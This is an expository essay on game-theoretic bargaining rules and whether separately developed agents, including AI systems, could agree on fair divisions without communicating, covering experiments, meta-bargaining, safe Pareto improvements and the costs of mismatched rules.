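Moore and colleagues also asked several language models the same questions, with descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. OpenAI's GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum, as people did, but it did worse than people on the control questions, where both rules favoured the same proposal. In the scenarios with gains of 1, 51 and 101, GPT-4 chose that proposal more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product, whereas people did so in every condition. Smaller models were closer to guessing.

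These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current systems would do. The task also did not require any model to divide gains with another model or predict the other model's choice.

### Agreement through a common origin

The people in these experiments had all learned to use money, and most had probably learned that equal shares are fair. If they agree, it may be because of this shared background rather than an argument that any agent would accept. The similar results in Paris and Tokyo suggest that the preference for equal money is not just a local custom. But an agent that had never used money could not discover that preference by reasoning about utilities.

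Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* describes a traveller from Leicester in 1910 who has arranged for a friend to meet her train in London at five past twelve. They realise, too late to communicate, that two trains arrive then, at different stations. Both know that the Midland Railway runs more trains on this route than its competitor, so both choose the Midland station and they meet. Their reasoning is sensible, but reason alone does not favour the Midland Railway. Two people who knew only the timetable for that hour would not have had this clue.

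Shared experience can also determine how people divide gains. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) had thirty students play 25 games in which one player could win $40 and the other $10. The players could not send messages. Each first demanded a share of the lottery tickets. If the demands were incompatible, each then chose whether to repeat their demand or accept the other's offer.

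For the first fifteen games, one group of ten unknowingly played against a computer that pushed them towards equal expected winnings, which meant 20% of the tickets for the $40 player and 80% for the $10 player. Another group played against a computer that pushed them towards equal numbers of tickets. A third group played among themselves throughout. In the last ten games, everyone played against members of their own group and could see how each opponent had recently behaved.

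| Group's earlier experience | Average share of the $40 player when the pair agreed | Pairs that failed to agree, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer pushed for a 20–80 split | 27% | 9 |
| Computer pushed for a 50–50 split | 50% | 9 |
| No computer opponents | 43% | 15 |

Roth and Schoumaker found no trend towards a common division among the three groups over the ten games. Such a trend should have appeared if the players' preferences and options had determined the outcome. Each group's expectations kept coming true because its members kept meeting people who shared them. The experimenters had chosen the second group's division, but an observer who saw only that group might have thought its members had all discovered the rational answer.

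Asking people what is fair, instead of watching what they do, does not seem to avoid this problem. After the games that Binmore and colleagues ran, the demands that a group's members called fair were close to those the group had ended up making. Their sense of fairness in the game seems to have followed their experience of it, so it is not separate evidence for the outcome.

Agreement among language models is even harder to interpret, because they are trained on much of the same text, including the bargaining literature that Treutlein's argument relies on. If two models recommend the Nash rule, they may be repeating the same source.

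Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that reason leads to a rule if the models learned from the same text, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that reason leads capable agents to the Nash rule, and that if it does, two capable models will both choose the rule 90% of the time. If it does not, their shared training text might still lead both to choose it 80% of the time. Seeing both choose it should then raise our confidence that reason leads to the rule only from 20% to 22%. Now suppose the models have nothing in common and, if reason does not lead to the Nash rule, each is equally likely to choose any of five rules. Both would then choose the Nash rule by chance only 4% of the time, so seeing both choose it should raise our confidence from 20% to 85%.

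Disagreement can mislead us too. Participants in the study by Moore and colleagues favoured the product more often when they had charts, which suggests that some of those without charts had trouble comparing the numbers. Limited ability may also explain GPT-4's poor results on the control questions. And AI systems may disagree simply because their developers trained them on different welfare functions, which are formulas for how good an outcome is for everyone together.

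Better evidence would come from capable reasoners who had formed their ideas separately. For example, researchers could train AI systems by different methods and in different environments, without human writing about bargaining or fairness. They could then give the systems asymmetric problems that have no common currency and on which the main rules give different answers. Each system would have to choose without seeing the others' choices. The researchers would also need to vary the labels and presentation, in case the systems were following a clue like the number of aces.

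The researchers should also look at how agreement changes with ability. If reason leads to one rule, more capable systems should agree on it more often, and early training on a different rule should matter less as they improve. If the agreement comes from similar training, it should weaken as the systems' training becomes less alike, even among very capable systems.

Agreement under these conditions would strongly support the convergence claim, though not the bolder claim that rationality requires the rule. If systems with separate origins understood all the theorems and still chose different rules, however capable they became, limited ability would no longer explain the disagreement, and the convergence claim would probably be false.

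## Can agents with different rules still reach a deal?

Agents who would divide the gains by different rules can still cooperate if they have a way to handle the difference. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several methods, but all of them require the agents to know something about each other, which makes them less useful to agents who cannot communicate.

### Bargaining over the rule

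If A wants the Nash rule and B wants the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they could bargain over which one to use. Economists call this meta-bargaining, and *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) proposed the first mechanism for it. Each agent names a rule and demands the utility that rule gives it. If the demands are incompatible, the mechanism removes every outcome in which either agent gets more than it demanded. The agents then apply their rules to the smaller feasible set, and the process repeats.

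In the running example, A first demands a utility of 0.667 and B demands 0.618. A keeps demanding 0.667 after each cut, because the Nash outcome is still available and the Nash rule satisfies IIA. B's demand falls, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on the most each agent could get, and the cuts lower B's maximum more than A's. B's demand drops to 0.597, then to 0.587 and 0.582, and approaches the 0.577 that B would get under the Nash rule.

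If both agents name the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A can therefore gain by switching to the Nash rule. If both name the scaled sum, B can gain by switching, because A's demand then falls from 0.75 to 0.667 after one cut. But if both name the Nash rule, neither can gain by naming another rule. Van Damme proves that no other rule has this property in every bargaining problem. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* also shows that a much weaker axiom, recursivity, can replace IIA in the argument for the Nash rule.

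The result depends on which rules the agents may name. Van Damme allows only rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity means that an agent never does worse when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Symmetry excludes a rule that always gives A everything. An agent who named that rule would never lower its demand, so the process would never reach agreement. Scale invariance excludes the egalitarian rule, so an egalitarian would have to give up its principle before the bargaining began. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) designed a different game that allows every bargaining rule and any number of players. That game also supports the Nash rule.

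If two silent agents both accepted van Damme's mechanism, each could work out that the Nash rule wins and use that rule without going through the mechanism. But each would have to know that the other had accepted it too, and there are other mechanisms. Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule wins, according to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003). *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies Chun's mechanism, and in one version only the egalitarian rule wins. A prefers van Damme's mechanism and B prefers Chun's, for the same reasons that they preferred different rules. They could look for a mechanism for choosing mechanisms, but they would have the same dispute about that.

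Even small changes to a negotiation procedure can change which rule it leads to. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a procedure that leads to the Nash rule if the agents can never revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if they always can.

A mechanism could also produce a compromise between the rules instead of choosing one. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, raise the disagreement point in stages until it reaches the Pareto frontier. For example, A and B might start again from the least that either of their rules gives each of them, which is (0.618, 0.577). From there, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give A 0.643 of the resource, with a difference of less than 0.00001. The rules nearly agree because only a short piece of the frontier is still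 in dispute. A short piece of a curve is nearly straight, and the two rules always agree on a straight frontier.

Agents with similar rules could each calculate the compromise without talking if they knew each other's rule and both accepted the procedure. But an agent can gain by exaggerating. If A named the scaled sum instead of the Nash rule, the new starting point would be (0.618, 0.5), and A would end up with about 0.69.

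### Making unfair deals costly

Yudkowsky's policy is to accept an unfair deal only if the other agent also loses out. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* shows how this policy could lead agents who do not share a "Galactic Schelling Point" to a compromise.

Suppose A and B play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. A thinks 12 each is fair, while B thinks this favours A too much and that A should get 11 and B 13. If A accepted B's split, other agents would have a reason to adopt B's idea of fairness, or to pretend to. If each insisted on its own idea of fairness, they would get 8 each.

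| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A's idea of a fair deal | 12 | 12 |
| B's idea of a fair deal | 11 | 13 |
| Yudkowsky's compromise | 10 | 11 |
| No deal | 8 | 8 |

Yudkowsky suggests that they could settle on (10, 11). B gets less than the 12 it would have had if it had accepted A's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own. B can say the same about A, who gets 10 instead of 11. Both still do better than with no deal. (The payoffs of this game would actually allow B at most 12.67 when A gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

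An agent can prepare a list of such deals. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the list begins with (100, 100) and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step is less fair to the agent that made the list and worse for the other agent. If the other agent has a similar list, starting from its own idea of fairness, the two lists should meet somewhere unless one agent's idea of fairness is extremely skewed. The lists should end well before the payoffs fall to what the agents would get without a deal.

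Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful variant in which each agent decides only what the other should get. In the table, B thinks A should get 11 and A thinks B should get 12, so the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In the running example, A would get the 0.618 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it, and B would get the 0.577 that the Nash rule gives it. Each loses about 7% of the utility it considers fair, and 5% of the resource goes unused.

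Armstrong's variant assumes that each agent's idea of fairness favours itself. If A supported the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B supported the Nash rule, they would award each other 0.667 and 0.618, which together is more than they have to divide. They would then need another rule for dividing what each was willing to give up.

A more serious objection is that an agent's own payoff no longer depends on how generous it is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines "pirates", agents who choose the worst outcome for the other agent from among those equally good for themselves. Under Armstrong's variant, a pirate could leave the other agent almost nothing without lowering its own payoff. It could also threaten to do this unless the other agent changed its idea of fairness. Under Yudkowsky's version, a pirate that tried this would lower its own payoff too.

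The size of the penalty is therefore a compromise. If both agents honestly disagree, they do best with a tiny penalty, which brings them close to Armstrong's outcome. But suppose most agents hold firm and a few give in to greedy claims. If an agent loses nothing by making greedy claims against the firm majority, every agent has a reason to make them, and two greedy agents who meet destroy most of the gains. Yudkowsky concludes that the penalty must outweigh what an agent could win from the few who give in. To set it correctly, an agent has to know roughly what share of agents give in.

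*Cooperative Oracles* turns these ideas into a formal procedure. Each agent has a "fair set", which contains every outcome in which it does not consider itself exploited. The agents choose an outcome that belongs to all their fair sets and is efficient among the outcomes that do. Such an outcome always exists if each agent has, whatever the others do, some response it would regard as fair to itself, and if these responses form a convex set and vary without sudden jumps as the others' behavior changes. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the fair sets overlap.

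One of its examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both always cooperate. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each will let the other have at most 0.8, minus a tenth of the amount by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them about 0.77. Under Armstrong's variant each would get 0.8, so the penalty lowers each player's payoff by about 0.03. Their inflated ideas of fairness cause a much larger loss of 0.2 each, since both could have had 1.

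The procedure doesn't always narrow the options to a single outcome. If one player regards as fair any outcome in which it cooperates, the other can cooperate or defect, and both resulting outcomes are efficient within the shared set. The procedure then picks one arbitrarily, although the players care very much which one it is.

Wholly silent agents could not use any of these versions unchanged. Yudkowsky assumes that the agents know each other's source code and can make binding agreements, and *Cooperative Oracles* concerns agents with an idealised ability to reason about one another's actions. A silent agent could try to imitate Armstrong's variant in the demand game by demanding only what it thinks the other considers fair. But if A expects B to do the same and demand only a third of the resource, A does better to demand two thirds. Unless something binds them to the procedure, each agent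 has a reason to demand more when it expects the other to be modest.

### Agents trained on different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained AI systems apply different standards to a bargaining problem. In one of their games, two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B they get (4, 1), if both choose S they get (2, 2), and otherwise they get nothing. The B outcome has the larger total, while the S outcome is better for the worse-off agent. Using a shared coin toss to choose between the two outcomes would give (3, 1.5) on average, which has the largest product of payoffs.

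The agents played this game repeatedly. Some learned by a method that accounts for how their behaviour affects what the other agent learns, but does not specify which outcome to aim for. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate training runs cooperated when they met. In the game with B and S, each run settled on an efficient outcome, but not always the same one, so agents from different runs often failed to match. The learning method and the game were the same in every run, which counts against the idea that learners will converge on the same outcome without a shared rule.

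Other agents cooperated by maximising an explicit welfare function, and punished opponents who seemed to be cheating. In a more complex game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to work together to take some of the coins, which were worth more to one player than to the other. Always taking these shared coins gave the largest total payoff. A standard that also penalised inequality allowed the disadvantaged player to take some coins for itself.

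The table gives a score for each pairing. A score of 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. The rows and columns represent different roles in the game.

| | Other player: total | Other player: total with a penalty for inequality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Total with a penalty for inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
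| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst score came from two players who followed different but reasonable standards of fairness. Some agents mistook behaviour that was fair by the other standard for cheating, and punished it. When the players swapped standards, the score was 0.92. A likely explanation is that each player's standard then favoured the other player, so neither saw anything to punish. Different ideas of fairness seem to do most damage when each agent's idea favours itself. We should expect agents to have such self-favouring standards if their owners choose them.

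The players in the last row and column were norm-adaptive, which means they could follow more than one standard. If such a player noticed that its opponent was following another standard in its set, it chose again at random from the set. It punished only behaviour that fitted no standard in the set. Making one player adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player was adaptive. In the game with B and S, cooperation failed only when the players had no standard in common.

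The drawback of flexibility is that an adaptive player always ends up following the standard of an opponent who refuses to adapt. If most agents are flexible, an agent can gain by being stubborn, but if both are stubborn, their original conflict remains. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove this trade-off. Suppose each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium that is optimal by its own standard. When the policies clash, neither agent can get more than it would in the other's equilibrium, since otherwise it could have gained by departing from that equilibrium. This limit is the same as Armstrong's outcome, at least when each agent does better under its own standard than under the other's. An agent that exceeds this limit against a wide range of opponents must be willing to give way, and some opponents can exploit that.

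These experiments date from 2021 and used small neural networks, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, and the researchers chose both standards in advance. Real agents might not recognise an unfamiliar standard as a standard. Agents that choose once and never see the result can't adapt to each other in this way, but an agent could still prepare for several standards if it had another way to predict which one the other agent would use.

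### Improving on failure without agreeing on fairness

All these methods require agents to move towards each other's idea of a fair division. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by changing how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over territory might hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting it equals its chance of winning the war. They avoid the losses from fighting and do not have to agree about who deserves the territory.

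*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work that Oesterheld did there in 2016. In its early form, an agent adopts an additional, harmless goal and responds to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against what it really cares about. Bargaining then goes on as before, but a threat does less harm if someone carries it out.

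*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents who each submit a computer program that can read the other's code. In its main example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 gives the owners payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3), and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. If each assistant thinks the other will probably give way to a firm demand, both insist on their favourite slot and the meeting doesn't happen, even though they can read each other's code.

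A renegotiation program can solve this problem. It first works out what would happen if both assistants followed their original programs. If the result would be wasteful and both renegotiation programs specify the same improvement, the assistants carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original programs. In this example, they might replace any failed meeting with one in slot 3. Neither assistant has to soften its original demand, because the improvement applies only when those demands conflict.

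The assistants still have to propose the same improvement, which looks like the original problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable improvements, and the set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a selection function picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

They then show that each agent has a reason to accept at least some improvements. Suppose the assistants would otherwise end up with (0, 0). The first assistant can safely add every outcome that gives the second owner exactly 1 and its own owner at least 1. The second owner gets at least 1 from any efficient outcome, so these additions give the second assistant no new reason to hold out for a better deal. If the first assistant had offered the second owner 2, the second assistant might have stopped accepting outcomes that the first preferred. By the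 same reasoning, the second assistant can add every outcome that gives the first owner exactly 1 and its own owner at least 1. The two additions overlap at (1, 1), so both owners get at least 1.

In general, the method guarantees each agent the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. The agents do not need to agree on what is fair, but the proof assumes that they expect no punishment for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these particular outcomes. They also need to use the same selection function, although DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no conflict of interest over which one, because an agent can compensate for any selection function by changing the set it announces.

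In the running example, the method guarantees each agent only 0, because the efficient outcomes include those in which one agent gets everything and the other gets 0. Each agent would also get 0 without a deal, so the guarantee adds nothing. It would matter if failing to reach a deal were worse than conceding everything. For example, if incompatible demands started a fight that left each agent with −0.5, the guarantee would raise both to at least 0. The agents may do better than the guarantee, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they do not always have a reason to. The method limits how badly bargaining can fail but does not determine how the gains are divided.

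Agents who cannot talk could use this method if they could read each other's code, because each writes its program alone. Without that access, an agent's program cannot determine whether the other agent is willing to renegotiate or what it would propose.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that do not require such transparency. They consider only promises that others can check afterwards from what the agents did. In their example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim that part by sending its navy or making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they get 2 each, and if both send their navies, they get −10 each.

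Each country might expect to get close to 5, so no single agreement would satisfy both. Instead, they agree to play a token game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. For each combination of words, they have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions. These lotteries can include outcomes that the countries would never reach by default. For example, if both claimed the whole seaway, one by navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1, a larger total than any outcome in the original dispute.

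| What the countries choose | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries could produce by tossing a coin between war and joint announcements.) The token game is therefore the same game measured in different units, so it is reasonable to assume the countries would play it the same way. If so, each outcome is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

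Like Nash, this argument uses scale invariance, but it assumes only that each country behaves the same when nothing but the units changes, not that any particular division is right. But the countries need to communicate, enforce their promises and share a source of random numbers, so silent agents could not play the token game.

Finding a suitable improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can quickly determine whether an improving token game exists when its outcomes can be lotteries. If the agents can only promise not to take certain actions, determining whether an improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. If all the agents can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, an improvement exists whenever the original game still has wasteful outcomes after removing actions that are always worse than some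 alternative.

### When a softer failure changes the demands

A safe Pareto improvement is safe only if the agents' original strategies stay the same. Suppose again that agent A thinks B will demand 0.4 of the resource with probability 0.4, 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. If a clash leaves both agents with nothing, A does best to demand 0.4. Now suppose they agree that each will get 0.25 after a clash. For any fixed pair of demands, this can't leave either agent worse off. But A's expected utility from demanding 0.5 rises to 0.425, from 0.35. That is more than the 0.4 it gets from the lower demand, so A now demands 0.5. If B demands 0.6, they clash and B gets 0.25, whereas before it would have got 0.6.

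Insurers call this moral hazard. B has a reason to join the agreement only if joining does not lead A to demand more. A could, for example, fix its demand without taking the agreement into account, but B would need a way to confirm that it had. It isn't yet clear exactly what condition B should insist on, or how AI developers could build systems that satisfy it.

This is one of the open problems behind the research agenda on safe Pareto improvements that CLR began in 2026. Another is that adopting a harmless additional goal may work only if an agent does it before making any other bargaining commitments, since a later version of the agent that no longer has anything real at stake could bargain recklessly. A developer could also accidentally rule out the method, for example by forbidding an AI system ever to change its goals. The ability to make commitments is also a risk. If two AI systems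 can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each can check what the other has done only after a delay, both may commit before they discover that their demands are incompatible.

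## What is lost if no canonical rule exists?

If capable agents do not all arrive at the same rule, two agents who cannot communicate will sometimes choose different divisions. How much they lose depends on how their choices combine. In the demand game, a small mismatch can destroy all the gains, but when each agent decides how to spend its own resources, a much larger mismatch may waste very little.

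### When a mismatch destroys the deal

Suppose A and B face the running example as a demand game, and each follows either the Nash rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

| | B follows Nash and demands 0.333 | B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 0.382 |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows Nash and demands 0.667** | The demands match | The demands total 1.049, so both get nothing |
| **A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 0.618** | The demands total 0.951, so 0.049 goes to waste | The demands match |

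If each agent is equally likely to follow either rule, one pairing in four fails. A's expected utility is then 0.476 and B's is 0.443. Each agent would do better if both were certain to use the same rule, even the one it likes less. A would get 0.618 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and B would get 0.577 under the Nash rule.

The two rules differ by only 5% of the resource, but the agents lose just as much from a clash however small the difference is. The number of rules in use does matter. If the agents choose at random among *n* rules that all give A different shares, they clash with probability (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). This is 3/8 for the four scale-invariant rules compared earlier, and it approaches one half as the number of rules grows. Agents who choose the rule that favours them will do worse than agents who choose at random. For example, they always clash if A always chooses Nash and B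 always chooses Kalai–Smorodinsky.

As in the earlier case with three likely rules, the agents can reduce the loss by being cautious. If each thinks the other is equally likely to use either rule, A does best to demand 0.618 and B 0.333. They then waste about a twentieth of the resource but never clash, as long as neither exploits the other's caution.

### When each agent spends its own resources

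Now suppose agents C and D each have one unit of resources and different goals. An amount *r* that either of them spends on C's goals adds √*r* to C's utility, and likewise for D. If both agents spend everything on their own goals, each gets 1. If both divide their resources equally between the two goals, each gets 2 × √0.5, or 1.414, so trade is worth 0.414 to each.

The agents may disagree about how much each goal should count. Suppose each maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with weight *w* on its own and 1 − *w* on the other's. Each agent then splits its resources between its own goals and the other's in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)², and gets a utility of 1/√(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

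| Weight each agent gives its own goals | Resources each spends on the other's goals | Utility of each | Gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.414 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 40% | 1.407 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 1.387 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1.265 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.104 | 75% |

Agents lose very little from small disagreements because the first gifts produce most of the gains. If C starts out spending everything on its own goals and then moves 1% of its resources to D's goals, C loses 0.005 and D gains 0.1. Treutlein credits this idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who called it marginal charity. Agents that give each other only a tenth of their resources still get 64% of the possible gains.

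A shared rule is also less valuable here than in the demand game, and one agent may be better off without it. If both agents give C's goals a weight of 0.6, C gets 1.664 and D gets 1.109. If each instead gives its own goals a weight of 0.6, D gets 1.387. D therefore has no reason to adopt C's weights to avoid a mismatch, whereas in the demand game B would rather accept A's rule than clash.

Disagreement can still hurt an agent who is more generous than its partner. If C weights both goals equally and D gives its own a weight of 0.9, D gets 1.70 and C gets 0.82, less than the 1 it would have had without trade. C loses by taking part whenever D's weight on its own goal is above about 0.77. An agent that expects to meet such partners may keep its resources for itself, so uncertainty about the rule could do more damage by discouraging trade than by distorting the trades that do happen.

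The choice between the two best-known rules hardly matters in Alice and Bob's trade. Each spends 1.846 units on Bob's aims under the Nash rule and 1.848 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The egalitarian rule, in the units given, would have each spend 2.054. If Alice followed the Nash rule and Bob the egalitarian rule, Alice would gain 1.100 from the trade, and she could have gained only 0.003 more without making Bob worse off.

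### Why different weights always waste something

Treutlein's theorem on weights explains why there is always some loss in the example of C and D when each favours its own goals. Each agent has its own frontier, made up of the best pairs of utilities it can produce for the two of them. An agent that maximises a weighted sum stops where the slope of its frontier matches the ratio of its weights. With a weight of 0.6 on its own goals, C stops where giving up a little more of its own utility would produce 1.5 times as much for D, and D stops at the corresponding point on its own frontier. If each then gave up another 0.01, each would receive about 0.015 from the other, so both would gain. Such an exchange is always available when agents use different weights, because their frontiers have different slopes at the points they choose.

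The theorem also covers agents who use the same weights. If those weights are all positive, the outcome is efficient. Each agent maximizes its own contribution to the weighted total, so the total is as large as possible. Any outcome that was better for one agent and no worse for the others would have a higher total, so no such outcome exists.

Treutlein assumes the agents' contributions add up, which excludes some values. For example, someone who cares about average happiness across the universe cannot judge what happens in one place separately from the rest. He also assumes the frontiers are smooth. At a sharp corner, agents with slightly different weights may choose the same point and lose nothing.

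The theorem proves that agents lose some of the gains when they use different weights, but not how much. The loss depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein considers logarithmic returns as well as square roots, drawing on Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where getting a deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share of it. The table compares these cases with one where returns hardly diminish. The last two columns give the proportion of the gains that the agents lose when both favour their own goals.

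| Utility from spending *r* on a goal | Each agent's resources | Gain from trade with equal weights | Lost at a weight of 0.6 | Lost at a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*^0.9 | 1 unit | 7% | 86% | Nearly all |
| √*r* | 1 unit | 41% | 7% | 36% |
| ln(1 + *r*) | 1 billion units | 93% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

In these cases, disagreement destroys the largest proportion of the gains when there is least to gain. When trade nearly doubles what each agent has, the agents keep almost all of the benefit even if they have quite different ideas of a fair division.

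Even larger gains may be possible without agreement on a rule. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone cares about, such as flourishing civilisations. If they all fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, so they are a thousand times better off than if they had all funded simulations. This example has a sharp corner of the kind Treutlein mentions. A person who maximised a weighted sum of everyone's interests would go back to funding simulations only if they weighted their own more than 1,001 times as heavily as each other person's, so people with very different ideas of fairness would all fund the shared good.

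Without such a shared good, Forethought expects much smaller gains. If two people's goals have constant returns and they seek compromises that serve both, trade can at most roughly double what each has. Forethought's larger figure also depends on people valuing the same thing. Someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. When people do value the same good, the main difficulty is getting them to contribute to it, since each would prefer to leave that to the others. Forethought argues that agents with correlated reasoning have no such incentive to free-ride.

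### Which case fits agents who never interact?

The gradual case is usually the better model for evidential cooperation, since nothing cancels Alice's gift if Bob gives less than she expected. Treutlein uses a standard bargaining model, in which everyone falls back to the disagreement point unless they all agree, but he acknowledges that this model fits evidential cooperation poorly. In a large population, any group that agreed on a compromise could carry it out without the rest. If one agent used an unusual rule, the others would lose some of its contribution but could still trade among themselves.

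The all-or-nothing case can return in acausal trade if agents cooperate only when they predict a division they consider fair. This condition would protect C from a partner like D, who takes a lot and gives almost nothing. But if C refuses to deal with anyone whose weights differ at all from its own, C and its partner lose all the gains in a disagreement where each would otherwise have lost 7% of them. A graduated penalty, like the one Yudkowsky proposed, is safer than an outright refusal.

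Some joint projects also have value only if the contributions fit together. If C and D each supplied half of a design and the halves were incompatible, both might get nothing. The square-root example leaves out such cases because its contributions simply add up.

### Forgone gains and active harm

If Alice and Bob never trade, Alice still has a utility of 10 and Bob still has 3.2, so they miss the gains from trade but lose nothing they already had. Failure does active harm when it leads to a fight or when an agent carries out a threat.

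The difference can determine whether trying to make a deal is worthwhile. Suppose that in the running example, incompatible demands start a fight that leaves A and B with −2 each. If each is equally likely to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's expected utility is now −0.02 and B's is −0.06. The loss from the one pairing in four that fails outweighs the gains from the other three, so both would be better off making no demands.

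The risk of a fight also gives the agents more reason to be careful. A now needs to be 98% sure that B will leave 0.667 before demanding it instead of a safe 0.618. When a clash left A with nothing, A needed to be only 93% sure.

Agents who can never affect each other cannot fight, though one could damage something in its own part of the universe that the other cares about. In Treutlein's game with a threat, the victim would lose six times as much if the threat were carried out as it would have gained from cooperation. But because agents who cannot communicate cannot announce threats, the danger is less obvious for them than for agents in contact.

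Forethought points out that a group united by shared values might be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, but it could be bad for agents who care more about preventing terrible outcomes than about creating good ones.

For agents who never interact, the lack of a canonical rule mostly means smaller gains. The worst losses are more likely among agents who can harm each other directly and who fix their demands before they know what the other will accept. Most of the recent work on this problem concerns advanced AI systems.

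### Would capable agents avoid conflict?

Two sides that go to war could both have done better by agreeing at the start to the division the war would produce. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call this the inefficiency puzzle of war and ask why intelligent actors would act in a way that leaves them all worse off than they could be.

Some people conclude that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. Suppose North and South dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 20, so each expects 30 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30. War makes sense only if they disagree about the odds. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would expect 60 from fighting, and no split could give both that much.

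On the optimistic view, rational agents would share their evidence until they agreed. North might have a secret weapon that would lose its value if South knew about it, but South could still commit to giving North a larger share if a trusted procedure confirmed that the weapon existed. Once the two sides agreed on each one's chance of winning, they could divide the prize in proportion to those chances and avoid the losses of a war.

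But dividing the prize by the odds of winning is only one of several bargaining rules. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the odds are even, but war would cost North 10 and South 40. Division by the odds gives each side 50. If both value the prize linearly, the Nash rule gives North 65 and South 35, because South has more to lose from a war. North could therefore demand 65 and South 50 even if they agreed about every fact.

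Political scientists who study war as a failure of bargaining often blame private information and the inability to make binding commitments. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both problems are especially likely in conflicts between AI systems and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Better technology might solve some of these problems, but the two sides would still disagree about which rule to use to divide the gains.

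In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni replies to the optimists that a choice can be sensible when an agent makes it and still end in a conflict that everyone regrets. Suppose war would reduce North's and South's payoffs by 60 each, so each expects −10 from fighting and would do better to surrender. Each can either insist on 80 or yield. If only one insists, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both yield, they get 50 each, and if both insist, they fight. A side that is 70% sure the other will yield expects 53 from insisting and 41 from yielding. If both sides believe this, both insist and they go to war.

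An optimist could answer that capable agents would not both be so confident and so wrong, or that they would find out more before committing. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) examines this answer for AI systems that can make fully credible commitments and have overcome the problem of private information. Each system bargains through a program whose demands can depend on the other's program.

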